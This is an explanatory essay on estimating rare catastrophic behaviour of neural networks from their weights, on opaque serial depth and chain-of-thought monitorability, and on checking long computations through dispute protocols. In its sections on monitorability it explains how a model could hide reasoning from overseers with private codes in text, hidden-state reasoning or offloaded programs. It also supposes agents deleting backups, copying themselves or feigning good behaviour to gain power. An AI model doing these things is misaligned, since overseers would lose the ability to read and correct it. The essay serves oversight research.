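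ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the estimator must deduce the average output from the network's structure, and must never assume that untried inputs resemble those it has tried. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the estimator tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and the network outputs 1 on each. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator has to answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has no reason yet to think the other inputs behave the same way.

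ARC argues that even such a cautious method could keep up with sampling. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits whose structure suggests that it outputs 1 half the time, although the true figure is 49%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the difference is too large to be chance, ARC reasons, something about the circuit must explain it.

Different parts of the circuit may use the same input. For example, treating the two halves of "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" as independent gives a probability of 1/16, but the true probability is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. An explanation can include the fact that x₂ is shared. Alternatively, the output may depend on only ten of the input bits, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations may happen to give 1. In that case there is no deeper reason for the 49%, but the explanation can list the ten bits. The estimator then checks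 the 1,024 combinations, which is less work than 10,000 random runs.

The conjecture extends well beyond circuits. For instance, it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths of each network's strategy.

### Advice, and a test of understanding

ARC also calls the explanation "advice". For a trained network, it would describe the structure that training has put into the weights, so that the estimator can account for which parts are not independent. People don't have to understand the explanation, and it may be as long and unreadable as the weights, so theorems showing that a faithful explanation must be long don't rule out this approach.

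An explanation would be of little use if nobody could find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle. In this version, an explaining algorithm tracks the training process and builds up the advice as the network trains. The algorithm must take no longer than training, up to a constant factor. If it takes the same time, producing the network and its explanation takes twice as much computation as training alone.

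The principle also provides a test of whether an explanation is complete. If an estimator given the explanation is less accurate than sampling with the same amount of compute, the explanation leaves out something that affects the network's behaviour. A plausible story about what certain neurons do would usually fail this test.

Passing the test proves less, especially for rare events. Sampling with N runs estimates a probability p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², which is no larger when N is at most about 1/p. So an estimator can match 1,000 runs of sampling on a one-in-a-million catastrophe by always answering 0. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on the hardest weights will do far better on weights with a lot of structure, such as those of trained networks, but the principle does not guarantee this.

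### Wide random networks, step by step

The best evidence that a network's behaviour can be estimated from its weights, without running it, comes from untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights W, where n is the network's width. Each hidden layer then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Every weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common starting point for training.

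The quantity to estimate is the average of each output when the inputs are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to find the average for that network. (The average over all such networks is simply zero.) One version of the method works as follows:

1. Start with the inputs, which all have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated.
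2. Multiply by the weights. If μ is the list of means and Σ the table of variances and covariances, they become Wμ and WΣWᵀ. This step is exact.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each number as normally distributed and calculate its new mean and variance. A number with mean 0 and variance 1, for example, now has mean 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and variance 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34. To update the covariance of two different numbers, multiply it by the probability that the first was positive and by the probability that the second was.
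4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix, and report the means of the outputs.

With one hidden layer, the answer is exact because the inputs to ReLU are normally distributed. Its outputs are not, since about half are 0, but each number in the next layer is a weighted sum of n of these outputs, and sums of many weakly related numbers are close to normal. This is why the method works better on wide networks.

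Wu and colleagues describe the remaining differences from a normal distribution with cumulants. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, third-order cumulants measure asymmetry and relationships among three numbers at once, and so on. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third order up are zero. The four steps above track cumulants up to order K = 2, and other versions include higher orders.

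For a fixed number of layers, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their basic method needs at most a constant multiple of that many operations. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly needs only about n/ε² when ε² is at most of order 1/n², so its advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proofs apply only to polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU, which is not a polynomial, comes from experiments. The guarantee covers the average error over random weights, so the error may be larger for an individual network.

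### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues experimented on networks up to 256 wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers. They ran each network on about 17 billion inputs to get nearly exact averages for comparison. At width 256 and for the same number of operations, the compact versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error on networks with two hidden layers, and between a tenth and a hundredth on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes increased the error.

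These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the methods often take longer than sampling in practice, because ARC made no serious attempt to optimise the programs.

The experiment on rare events matters more to an overseer. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of four-layer networks to output 1 when a number exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. They allowed the method about as many operations as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is worse than answering 0 for probabilities below about one in 5,700. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives down to nearly one in 57 million. For still rarer events, no method did much better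 than answering 0.

Hilton described earlier experiments in which he and Gabriel Wu tried to estimate how often small language models, with one to four layers, would rank a given rare token as most likely. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for the bias the search introduces. Another fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs and uses it to calculate how often the token would rank first. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which still runs the model, gave the better estimates.

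### A public contest

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning contests, invited the public to find better methods for estimating the behaviour of random networks. Contestants could sample, analyse the weights or combine the two, within a fixed number of operations. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that existing mechanistic methods break down as networks get deeper, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

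The first phase did not support this expectation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks were 256 wide with 32 layers, four times as many layers as in the warm-up round. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations, enough for roughly 65,000 plain runs. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, although AIcrowd had not yet finished privately re-evaluating the entries.

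Contestants' measurements help explain why. One participant collected them, with help from a language model, in an unofficial survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*. In one team's tests, the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from a factor of 46 with 4 layers to 1.3 with 32. With 32 layers, the fourth-order method ran out of memory even on a machine with 122 gigabytes. Small errors in the means accumulate from layer to layer, and using more computation on the same formulas does not remove them. The contestants had also made sampling considerably more efficient, for instance by spreading the inputs evenly over all directions.

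Several teams found that mechanistic estimates were more useful for improving sampling than for replacing it. One team calculated the averages at the sixth layer from the weights, measured how far its random sample's averages were from them, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This made the error 2.39 times smaller. Another team used a quick calculation to identify neurons that are almost always active or almost always 0, and concentrated its sampling on the rest.

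In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry measured how deep a network has to be before sampling becomes more accurate than the formulas. The crossover came at about 24 layers for networks 64 wide and beyond 48 layers for networks 1,024 wide. This fits the conjecture by Wu and colleagues that the formulas' squared error grows roughly as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. Sampling error does not grow with depth.

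For the second phase, which closes on 17 October 2026, AIcrowd changed the networks to 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to make cumulant methods more competitive. A win for those methods would therefore be weaker evidence than a first-phase win would have been.

### Why processes without shortcuts are the hard case

The lack of a shortcut does not refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle allows an estimator to take as much time as sampling. For example, nothing is random when rule 30 starts from a single black cell, so an estimator can satisfy the principle by running the automaton once and reporting the result.

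An average can also be easy to calculate even when no individual run is easy to predict. With a random starting row, every later cell of rule 30 is black with probability exactly 1/2, by the counting argument. Suppose, as another example, that an AI agent deletes a customer's backup whenever a good hash of its working log begins with 20 zero bits. Nobody knows how to tell which runs will delete the backup without computing the hash. But anyone who finds this condition in the agent's program can estimate the probability as 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, without doing the three million runs needed to estimate it by sampling.

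Rule 110 shows how this kind of reasoning can fail. If fair coin tosses set the starting row, each cell on the next row is black with probability 5/8, because five of the eight patterns produce a black cell. For the row after that, treating neighbouring cells as independent gives

3 × (5/8)² × (3/8) + 2 × (5/8) × (3/8)² = 315/512,

or about 0.615. The true value, from counting all 32 patterns of five starting cells, is 17/32, or about 0.531. Neighbouring cells share two of the three cells above them, so three black cells in a row, which produce a white cell, are more common than the calculation assumes. One can correct for this by tracking blocks of cells instead of single cells. But an exact answer after t steps may require blocks of 2t + 1 starting cells, and the number of possible blocks grows exponentially.

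In a random network, every layer has new weights that mix all the numbers, which keeps such correlations small. An automaton applies the same rule to the same neighbours at every step, so correlations can persist and build up. Wu and colleagues list the average behaviour of cellular automata as one setting for investigating the conjecture, but they have no result for it.

Recurrent neural networks, which repeatedly apply the same weights to their own previous state, present a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects random recurrent networks to be much harder to estimate than multilayer perceptrons, because they can in principle carry out any computation and are more likely to develop interesting structure. A language model that writes thousands of tokens also reuses its weights at every step. In its most general form, the principle covers every computer program that is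 stopped after a fixed number of steps, such as a million. ARC points out that an estimator for this case would also solve all the others.

### Reasons to doubt that it will scale

Even for random multilayer perceptrons, nobody has shown how to match sampling in every case. The problem is open when the number of layers grows without limit, and when the network stays narrow while the required error shrinks towards zero.

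Trained networks are a bigger problem, because training can create the relationships that the method assumes are weak. For example, a tiny network can compute the absolute value of a standard normal input x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The output has a mean of about 0.80 and a standard deviation of about 0.60. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸, but |x| exceeds 4 with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is over a thousand times higher. Advice that the output is an absolute value would remove this error. In a large network, someone would have to find thousands of such relationships without knowing what to look for.

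The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not yet know what this advice should look like. Its best guess is some form of compression, in which a short description of the structure makes the rest of the weights look random. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher giving his personal view writes that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand." He adds that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

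Such failure would still not refute the principle. The principle is only that a suitable explanation exists, and "mechanistic" has no exact definition, so a defender could always reply that researchers haven't found the right explanation yet.

Someone could also hide a network's structure deliberately. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its text than from its inputs and outputs. If a developer's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to record the structure during training, before anything can hide it. An overseer who receives only the finished weights could not do this.

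The estimator also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for normally distributed numbers but not for the requests people will send to a chatbot. ARC considers it safe to learn about the inputs from samples, since people's questions, unlike a model's weights, have not gone through a training process that might favour deception. ARC has spent little time on the details. Someone must also define a catastrophe precisely enough for a program to recognise one in the model's output, and a capable model may find outputs that fool the program.

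Finally, an overseer would have little basis for checking the estimate. Sampling gives a margin of error that holds for any network if the test inputs are representative, whereas the guarantee for cumulant propagation holds only on average over random weights. If an estimator puts the probability of a catastrophe in a trained network at one in a billion, confirming this by sampling would take about three billion runs. ARC does not require the estimator to verify the advice it receives, and argues that this is acceptable when an algorithm has produced the advice by monitoring training. An overseer who gets the advice from the network's developer would have to trust that the developer ran that algorithm honestly.

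## Long serial reasoning and what an overseer can read

The lack of a shortcut usually makes oversight harder, but it can help when the system being overseen is a language model. Most language models are transformers, which process many tokens in parallel but send each one through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back in later forward passes. This written reasoning before the answer, called the chain of thought, is usually in ordinary language, so an overseer can read it.

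Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued on these grounds that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks. Their argument depends on how information moves through a transformer. At each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the layer below, at its own position and earlier ones, so information can move up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. The last layer's result can reach the first layer only as the token the model writes. Google DeepMind's open Gemma 3 models have a vocabulary of 262,144 (2^18) tokens, so each token they write carries at most 18 bits.

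The argument fails for tasks that have a suitable shortcut, such as predicting rule 90. A transformer with the right weights could do this in one forward pass and write only the answer. For rule 110, nobody knows a general method that needs far fewer rounds than steps, so a model predicting a distant row may need to write out some of the rows in between.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

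Complexity theorists compare transformers with threshold circuits. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least a certain number of them are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of these gates can solve when the number of layers stays fixed and the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. It includes adding, multiplying and sorting long lists of numbers.

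*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that these circuits can imitate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

Every problem in TC⁰ is in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. So if L is smaller than P, some problems in P are too hard for any such transformer to solve in one pass. If P and NC differ, predicting rule 110 is one of these problems, because it is P-complete. Most researchers believe both conditions hold, but neither has been proved.

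A chain of thought removes this limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any circuit with T gates if it writes about T tokens. Each token records the output of one gate, and later passes look up the outputs they need. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so a polynomial number of tokens is enough to solve it. However, the result allows different weights for each input length, while a real model uses the same weights for all lengths.

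An overseer would also like to know how much text a model must write. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves a minimum for an idealised transformer in which each attention head, the part that fetches information from other tokens, reads from only one position. To find out whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of 1s, this model must write a number of tokens at least proportional to N. A threshold circuit can solve the same problem with a fixed number of layers, so the amount of text a task requires can depend on how the transformer is idealised.

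These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. They don't give the number of hidden steps available to a model with 26 layers and a maximum input length of 32,768 tokens.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a way to calculate that number. They describe a network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate can combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the maximum. It can also apply a function to a single number, as long as the function consists of smooth pieces. (More exactly, each piece must be analytic.) The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network f is

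Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (max over paths p in C of length(p)).

The number of gates in the circuits may grow at most polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without this limit, a huge lookup table listing the output for every input could replace a long computation.

The opaque serial depth is the largest depth of any part of the computation between points that people can interpret, such as the tokens in a chain of thought. A model that writes 10,000 readable tokens still has an opaque serial depth of about one forward pass.

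The minimum is usually too hard to find, but any circuit that computes the network gives an upper bound on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this using a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron adds up its inputs and then applies ReLU.

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
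- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1 step), adds them in pairs and then adds the two sums (2 steps), and applies ReLU (1 step), for a total of 4.
- The output takes 1 step to multiply four numbers and 2 steps to add them, for a total of 3.

The bound is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, but the true minimum, which is the network's depth, is 1. The network has a single input, so its output is a piecewise linear function of one number, and the definition allows a single gate to compute any such function.

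For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they analysed, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a bound of 4,490 steps. In 22 of the model's 26 layers, each token can read only from a window of 512 tokens, and each of these layers takes 169 steps. In the other four, a token can read from the whole text, and each layer takes 181 steps at the maximum length. Converting tokens to vectors and back adds 48 steps, so the total is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490. The bound for the 27B model, which has 62 layers, is 11,662. Longer texts raise the bound only slightly, because adding up twice as many numbers takes only one more round. For the 1B model, doubling the length of the text adds 8 steps.

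They also released a program that calculates such bounds in seconds, although its results for these models are about 28% higher than the bounds calculated by hand. For a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel subnetworks, the program gave a bound of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token. They conclude that mixtures of experts likely have lower depth. The comparison is weak evidence because the mixture had 28 layers to Gemma's 48, and they evaluated it on 512 tokens rather than Gemma's maximum of about 128,000.

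An upper bound on the number of hidden steps a model can chain together is a cautious estimate for an overseer, since the model cannot exceed it. But the bound doesn't show that any model makes good use of that many steps.

### Architectures that hide more steps

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the length of each vector, T is the number of tokens, and H is the number of reasoning steps a model takes without writing text. The formulas leave out constant factors.

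| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth | Longest hidden path |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | One forward pass |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | Up through the layers and along the whole text |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states | H × L(log T + log D) | All H passes, one after another |
| Network with persistent opaque memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | Everything that contributed to the stored memory |

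A recurrent network carries a hidden state from each token to the next, so its longest hidden path grows in proportion to the text's length. In the third design, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. If Gemma 3 1B took 10,000 reasoning steps this way, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 45 million. With persistent memory, the model could retrieve a vector, process it and store the result for another conversation, and repeat this indefinitely. The table is based on the assumption that nobody can interpret the hidden states, but researchers might learn to read some of them, as they can with parts of the vectors in Claude models using the Jacobian lens.

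Some recurrent networks have shortcuts. Mamba, a competitor to the transformer, normally updates a hidden state one token at a time, but a parallel calculation gets the same result in far fewer sequential steps. Its serial depth is therefore only moderately higher than a transformer's, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

### Redwood Research's version

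Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in a computation are interpretable. Sheffield and colleagues, who wrote their paper at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a fixed standard. It concerns pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of mostly human-made material. A point in the computation counts as an interpretable bottleneck if it meets three conditions:

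- pre-training taught the model to produce text, code, images or other human-understandable material at that point;
- the model's outputs there use only tokens whose meanings come from pre-training;
- developers have not changed the model so that it treats those outputs as a different type of data.

A model fails this test if it feeds its final vector back in or reasons in newly invented tokens or mixtures of several tokens. It also fails if its developers adjust the weights by tracing errors back through the bottleneck, since this could turn the tokens into a private code. Ordinary later training does not affect the classification. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that developers can work out a model's depth before training it. The drawback is that the depth can stay the same while the chain of thought becomes unreadable.

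They call the result NLS depth, for the depth between points rooted in natural language. It also uses more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Several simple operations then fit into one gate, and the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Because the number depends so much on the definition and on how much effort goes into optimising the circuit, they recommend reporting a secret model's depth as a multiple of a public model's.

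Across open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. None that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used for each token, so doubling the depth takes about 16 times as many parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, and developers increase these parameters in proportion to the square root of compute, depth will grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years. Switching to 1,000 steps of hidden reasoning would multiply depth by 1,000 at once.

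Two models stand out from the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers, twice in each of its 61 layers, which adds about 100 steps each time and about 12,200 in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure, because so small a calculation, with no learned parameters, cannot hide a plan. They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a recurrent form of attention. Interpreting a depth figure therefore requires knowing which operations produced it.

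Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks developers to do three things:

- **Report depth.** They should regularly publish the rough range of opaque serial depths among their near-frontier models, and an outside evaluator should verify it. Near-frontier models include internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.
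- **Share evidence.** They should publish what they know about how well people can monitor these models, and let outside experts see the full results and run experiments of their own.
- **Publish a policy.** They should explain which designs they think would make monitoring much harder, what evidence would change their minds, and how they will trade performance against monitorability.

Redwood Research suggests that the evaluator could interview employees instead of seeing a secret design, if employees could also tell the evaluator about any false statements. It acknowledges that measuring depth can miss some dangers. For example, if several AI agents shared parts of their internal state, they could exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little depth.

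The proposal came in the same month as OpenAI's report that monitorability had decreased in its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

### Training networks to predict cellular automata

Cellular automata can directly test whether networks need written steps, because the experimenter controls how many steps separate the question from the answer. In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, Burtsev (2024) trained a four-layer transformer on rows of 20 cells. Each new cell depended on five cells in the row above, which allows about 4.3 billion rules. The network was given ten successive rows and had to predict a later one. The test rules did not appear in training, so the network could not succeed by memorising them.

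*Beyond Memorization* (2025) repeats the experiment with a stricter measure, counting a prediction as correct only if all 20 cells are right. Some of its networks also learned to write out the intermediate rows.

| Steps ahead | Share of cells correct (Burtsev) | Share of whole rows correct (*Beyond Memorization*) | Whole rows correct with written steps (*Beyond Memorization*) |
|---|---|---|---|
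| 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 | over 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | over 0.90 |
| 3 | below 0.75 | below 0.25 | over 0.90 |
| 4 | below 0.75 | below 0.25 | over 0.90 |

Even when Burtsev gave the network the rule, it got only about 75% of cells right three and four steps ahead, though it was almost perfect at one and two. Adding layers helped. When he trained a network to predict the next four rows at once, it needed 2 layers for one step, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four. In *Beyond Memorization*, however, predictions four steps ahead remained poor even with 16 layers. The two results are hard to compare because the papers score predictions differently and Burtsev's network was also trained on the rows in between. Making the vectors longer had little effect.

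These failures show what the networks learned rather than the most they could compute. Applying a known rule to five cells takes a few elementary operations, and a single layer of Gemma 3 allows about 170 in succession, so four steps of an automaton should fit easily into ten layers. Trained transformers seem to use much less serial depth than the upper bounds allow. This helps an overseer, but better training might close the gap.

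A network can also learn to write out steps without examples to copy. In one experiment in *Beyond Memorization*, a network could write extra tokens before answering and was rewarded for the accuracy of the final row. It learned to predict three steps ahead. The reward did not depend on whether a person could understand the extra tokens.

Hidden computation can replace some of the written steps. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026) gave a small network four separate rows of 24 cells and asked for the first cell of each after a fixed number of steps of rule 110. They cleared the rows from its context before it answered and allowed one forward pass per answer, so it had to do most of the work while reading and store the results in an internal memory. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, even though the amount to remember stayed the same.

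At 32 steps, the network reached about 10% accuracy after training on nearly five billion tokens. If the score requires all four cells to be right, guessing would give about 6%. When Lee and colleagues let the network go over each row several times before clearing it, accuracy rose to about 20% with two passes and above 30% with three or four. The network wrote no text during these extra passes, so an overseer would have had nothing to read. The improvement is modest, and the networks all had the same amount of training, so longer training might have helped the single-pass version.

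Whether a network can skip steps also depends on what it is predicting. *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) compares billiards with the Game of Life, using networks that generate several video frames. A network can extrapolate a rolling ball across many frames because the ball's motion follows a simple formula between collisions. In the Game of Life, the networks could not skip steps of the rule in one call.

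### How much fits into one forward pass

A transformer can compute only a limited number of successive steps without writing anything down, but several thousand may be enough for a great deal of hidden reasoning. Each step can also involve a huge number of parallel operations. Gemma 3 1B performs roughly two billion additions and multiplications for every token. Models already complete several steps of reasoning without writing them down, as the Jacobian lens showed with a short arithmetic problem.

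Sheffield and colleagues expect the most worrying plans to need much longer chains of reasoning. Their examples include an AI system secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of itself, or behaving well throughout training in order to gain power later. To do this well, a system might have to develop a strategy, find its weak points and revise it several times. Complexity theory offers some support for this view. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that low-depth circuits probably cannot do the planning required in a simple model of a world with chance events.

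But that result concerns the hardest cases, and a particular harmful plan may be easy to work out. An agent that deletes a customer's backup because the disk is nearly full does not need a long strategy. A system may also have learned a plan from its training data and only need to recall it. No theorem shows that harmful reasoning in general takes more steps than one forward pass provides.

An agent with tools can also do long serial computations outside its own network. It could write a ten-line program that runs rule 110 for a million steps, then read the result. The definition of NLS depth doesn't count the computer running that program as part of the AI system. An overseer could read the program but would see none of the million steps unless someone recorded them.

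### When the text is necessary but unreadable

The theorems require some information to pass through the tokens, but they don't restrict how the model encodes it. Suppose a model has to predict rule 110 and writes every intermediate row as a list of words, with "apple" for 0000, "river" for 0001 and so on. The list contains the whole computation, but an overseer who doesn't know the code can't follow it. A more careful code could make the text look like an ordinary story. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that transformers can in theory hide reasoning in text so well that nobody can detect it.

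Some real chains of thought have already become strange. The forum post *on keeping chains of thought monitorable* gives the example "glean disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Pre-training favors readable text because it teaches models to use words as people do. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving tasks, which gives it another reason to choose particular words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much more of this training could make the text less interpretable. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) also listed several threats to monitorability: drift away from clear English, direct and indirect pressure from training, and a move to reasoning in hidden states.

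So far, the text has often been useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concluded that monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with tasks that models could do well only by writing out their reasoning, and the models found it difficult to do these tasks while hiding their intentions from a monitor. These experiments give an overseer better evidence than a low serial depth does, because they test whether the text reveals the reasoning. The results may not apply to models with more training or a stronger incentive to hide something.

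Researchers can test for a private code in a model's chain of thought by paraphrasing the text, keeping its ordinary meaning, and checking whether the model still gets the right answer. If "river" stands for 0001, replacing it with "stream" destroys that information, and the model should fail. Good performance after paraphrasing suggests that the ordinary meaning was enough. But paraphrasing can also disrupt a model that uses no code if it wasn't trained on such text, so some researchers first train the model briefly on paraphrased examples.

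The paraphrasing has to happen often, because a model could otherwise do many steps in a hidden code and then state the result in plain English, and that result would survive the rewording. Even frequent paraphrasing can miss a code that the model uses only once, at the moment when it matters. It also takes much more computation, because the model has to process the altered text again after each change. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest using it sparingly, for instance in important security applications. For most long runs, an overseer would have to rely on the original text and on some way to check it with less effort than the model spent.

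## Checking a result without redoing the computation

An overseer can check the result of a long computation with less work than repeating it, even if the computation has no known shortcut. In that case, the overseer needs something besides the result, such as a record of the steps that nobody can alter afterwards, or a rival who looks for mistakes.

### Finding one disputed step

Suppose Alice and Bob have each run rule 110 for 1,000,000 steps from a single black cell, and they disagree about the last row. Under rule 110, a cell turns white if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 000, and black otherwise. The pattern can grow by one cell at each step, so the run takes about half a trillion cell updates, but a judge can find out who is wrong by checking only one update.

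Alice and Bob must first commit to their records, so that neither can change an entry during the dispute. Each uses a hash function to turn every row into a short string. They then hash these strings in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until only one string is left. Computer scientists call this structure a hash tree. The top hash depends on every row, and 20 levels are enough for the whole record because 2^20 is 1,048,576. The dispute then goes as follows:

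1. Alice and Bob send the judge their top hashes, which differ because their records differ.
2. Each of them reveals the two hashes that produce the top one. One covers the earlier half of the record and the other covers the later half.
3. If Alice and Bob have different hashes for the earlier half, the judge continues with that half. Otherwise, the judge continues with the later half.
4. After 20 rounds of halving, the judge reaches the first row on which the records differ.
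5. If each row's hash is itself the top of a hash tree of cells, another 20 rounds find the first cell that differs in that row.
6. The judge asks for the three cells above it, along with the hashes that tie them to the previous row, on which Alice and Bob agree. If the three cells are 110, the new cell has to be black, and whoever recorded a white cell is wrong.

The judge computes fewer than 200 hashes and looks up one entry in the rule's table. Doubling the number of steps would add only two rounds, one because there are twice as many rows and one because each row is twice as long. The method doesn't use any regularity in rule 110, so it works even if there is no shortcut for predicting rule 110. Alice and Bob each still have to run the whole computation.

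*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) describes a similar search for disputes about computer programs. The judge's effort grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the size of the memory. *Dave* (2024) also settles disputes by checking a single step, but a party who fails to answer in time loses too. Otherwise a liar could avoid losing by not responding.

The judge can rely on the outcome only if at least one party is honest. If Alice and Bob agree on the same false result, there is no dispute, and the judge accepts it. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes discouraging such collusion by paying a large reward to a party who breaks the agreement by telling the truth. The commitments must also be binding. If Alice could find two records with the same hash, she could switch between them during the dispute. Nobody knows how to find two such records for a good hash function,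 though it hasn't been proved impossible.

The same search could settle a dispute about an AI agent's run of 10,000 forward passes. Fourteen rounds of halving would find the first disputed pass, and more rounds would narrow the dispute to a single operation within it. *Verde* (2025) applies this approach to machine-learning programs that a client sends to several computing companies. An AI agent's run has two complications that rule 110 doesn't. Computers round the numbers in a neural network, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, so two honest companies can get different results unless they fix that order. The record must also include every web page or file the agent read, because the judge cannot recompute those.

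### Questioning a single prover

If only one party has run the computation, the judge has no rival record to compare with that party's. Checking random cells would not help much, because one false cell among half a trillion could change the result. A judge who checked 1,000 random cells would have about one chance in 500 million of finding it.

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier asks a powerful prover random questions that are hard to answer consistently if the prover is lying. The sum-check protocol shows how this works. Take the lender's system that approves applicants who have an income (a) and either savings (b) or a guarantor (c). The polynomial a(b + c − bc) equals 1 for approved applicants and 0 for the others. A prover claims that three of the eight possible combinations lead to approval, so the polynomial's eight values add up to 3. The verifier checks this without going through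 the combinations:

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over all values of b and c, leaves a as an unknown, and sends the result, 3a. The verifier puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 0 + 3 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 5, which turns 3a into 15. The prover must now show that the sum over b and c is 15 when a is 5. Leaving b as an unknown, the prover sends 5b + 5. Its values for b = 0 and b = 1 are 5 and 10, which add up to 15.
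3. The verifier picks b = 3, which turns 5b + 5 into 20. The prover sends 15 − 10c, whose values for c = 0 and c = 1 are 15 and 5, which add up to 20.
4. The verifier picks c = 7, which turns 15 − 10c into −55. The verifier then calculates the polynomial directly and gets 5 × (3 + 7 − 21) = −55.

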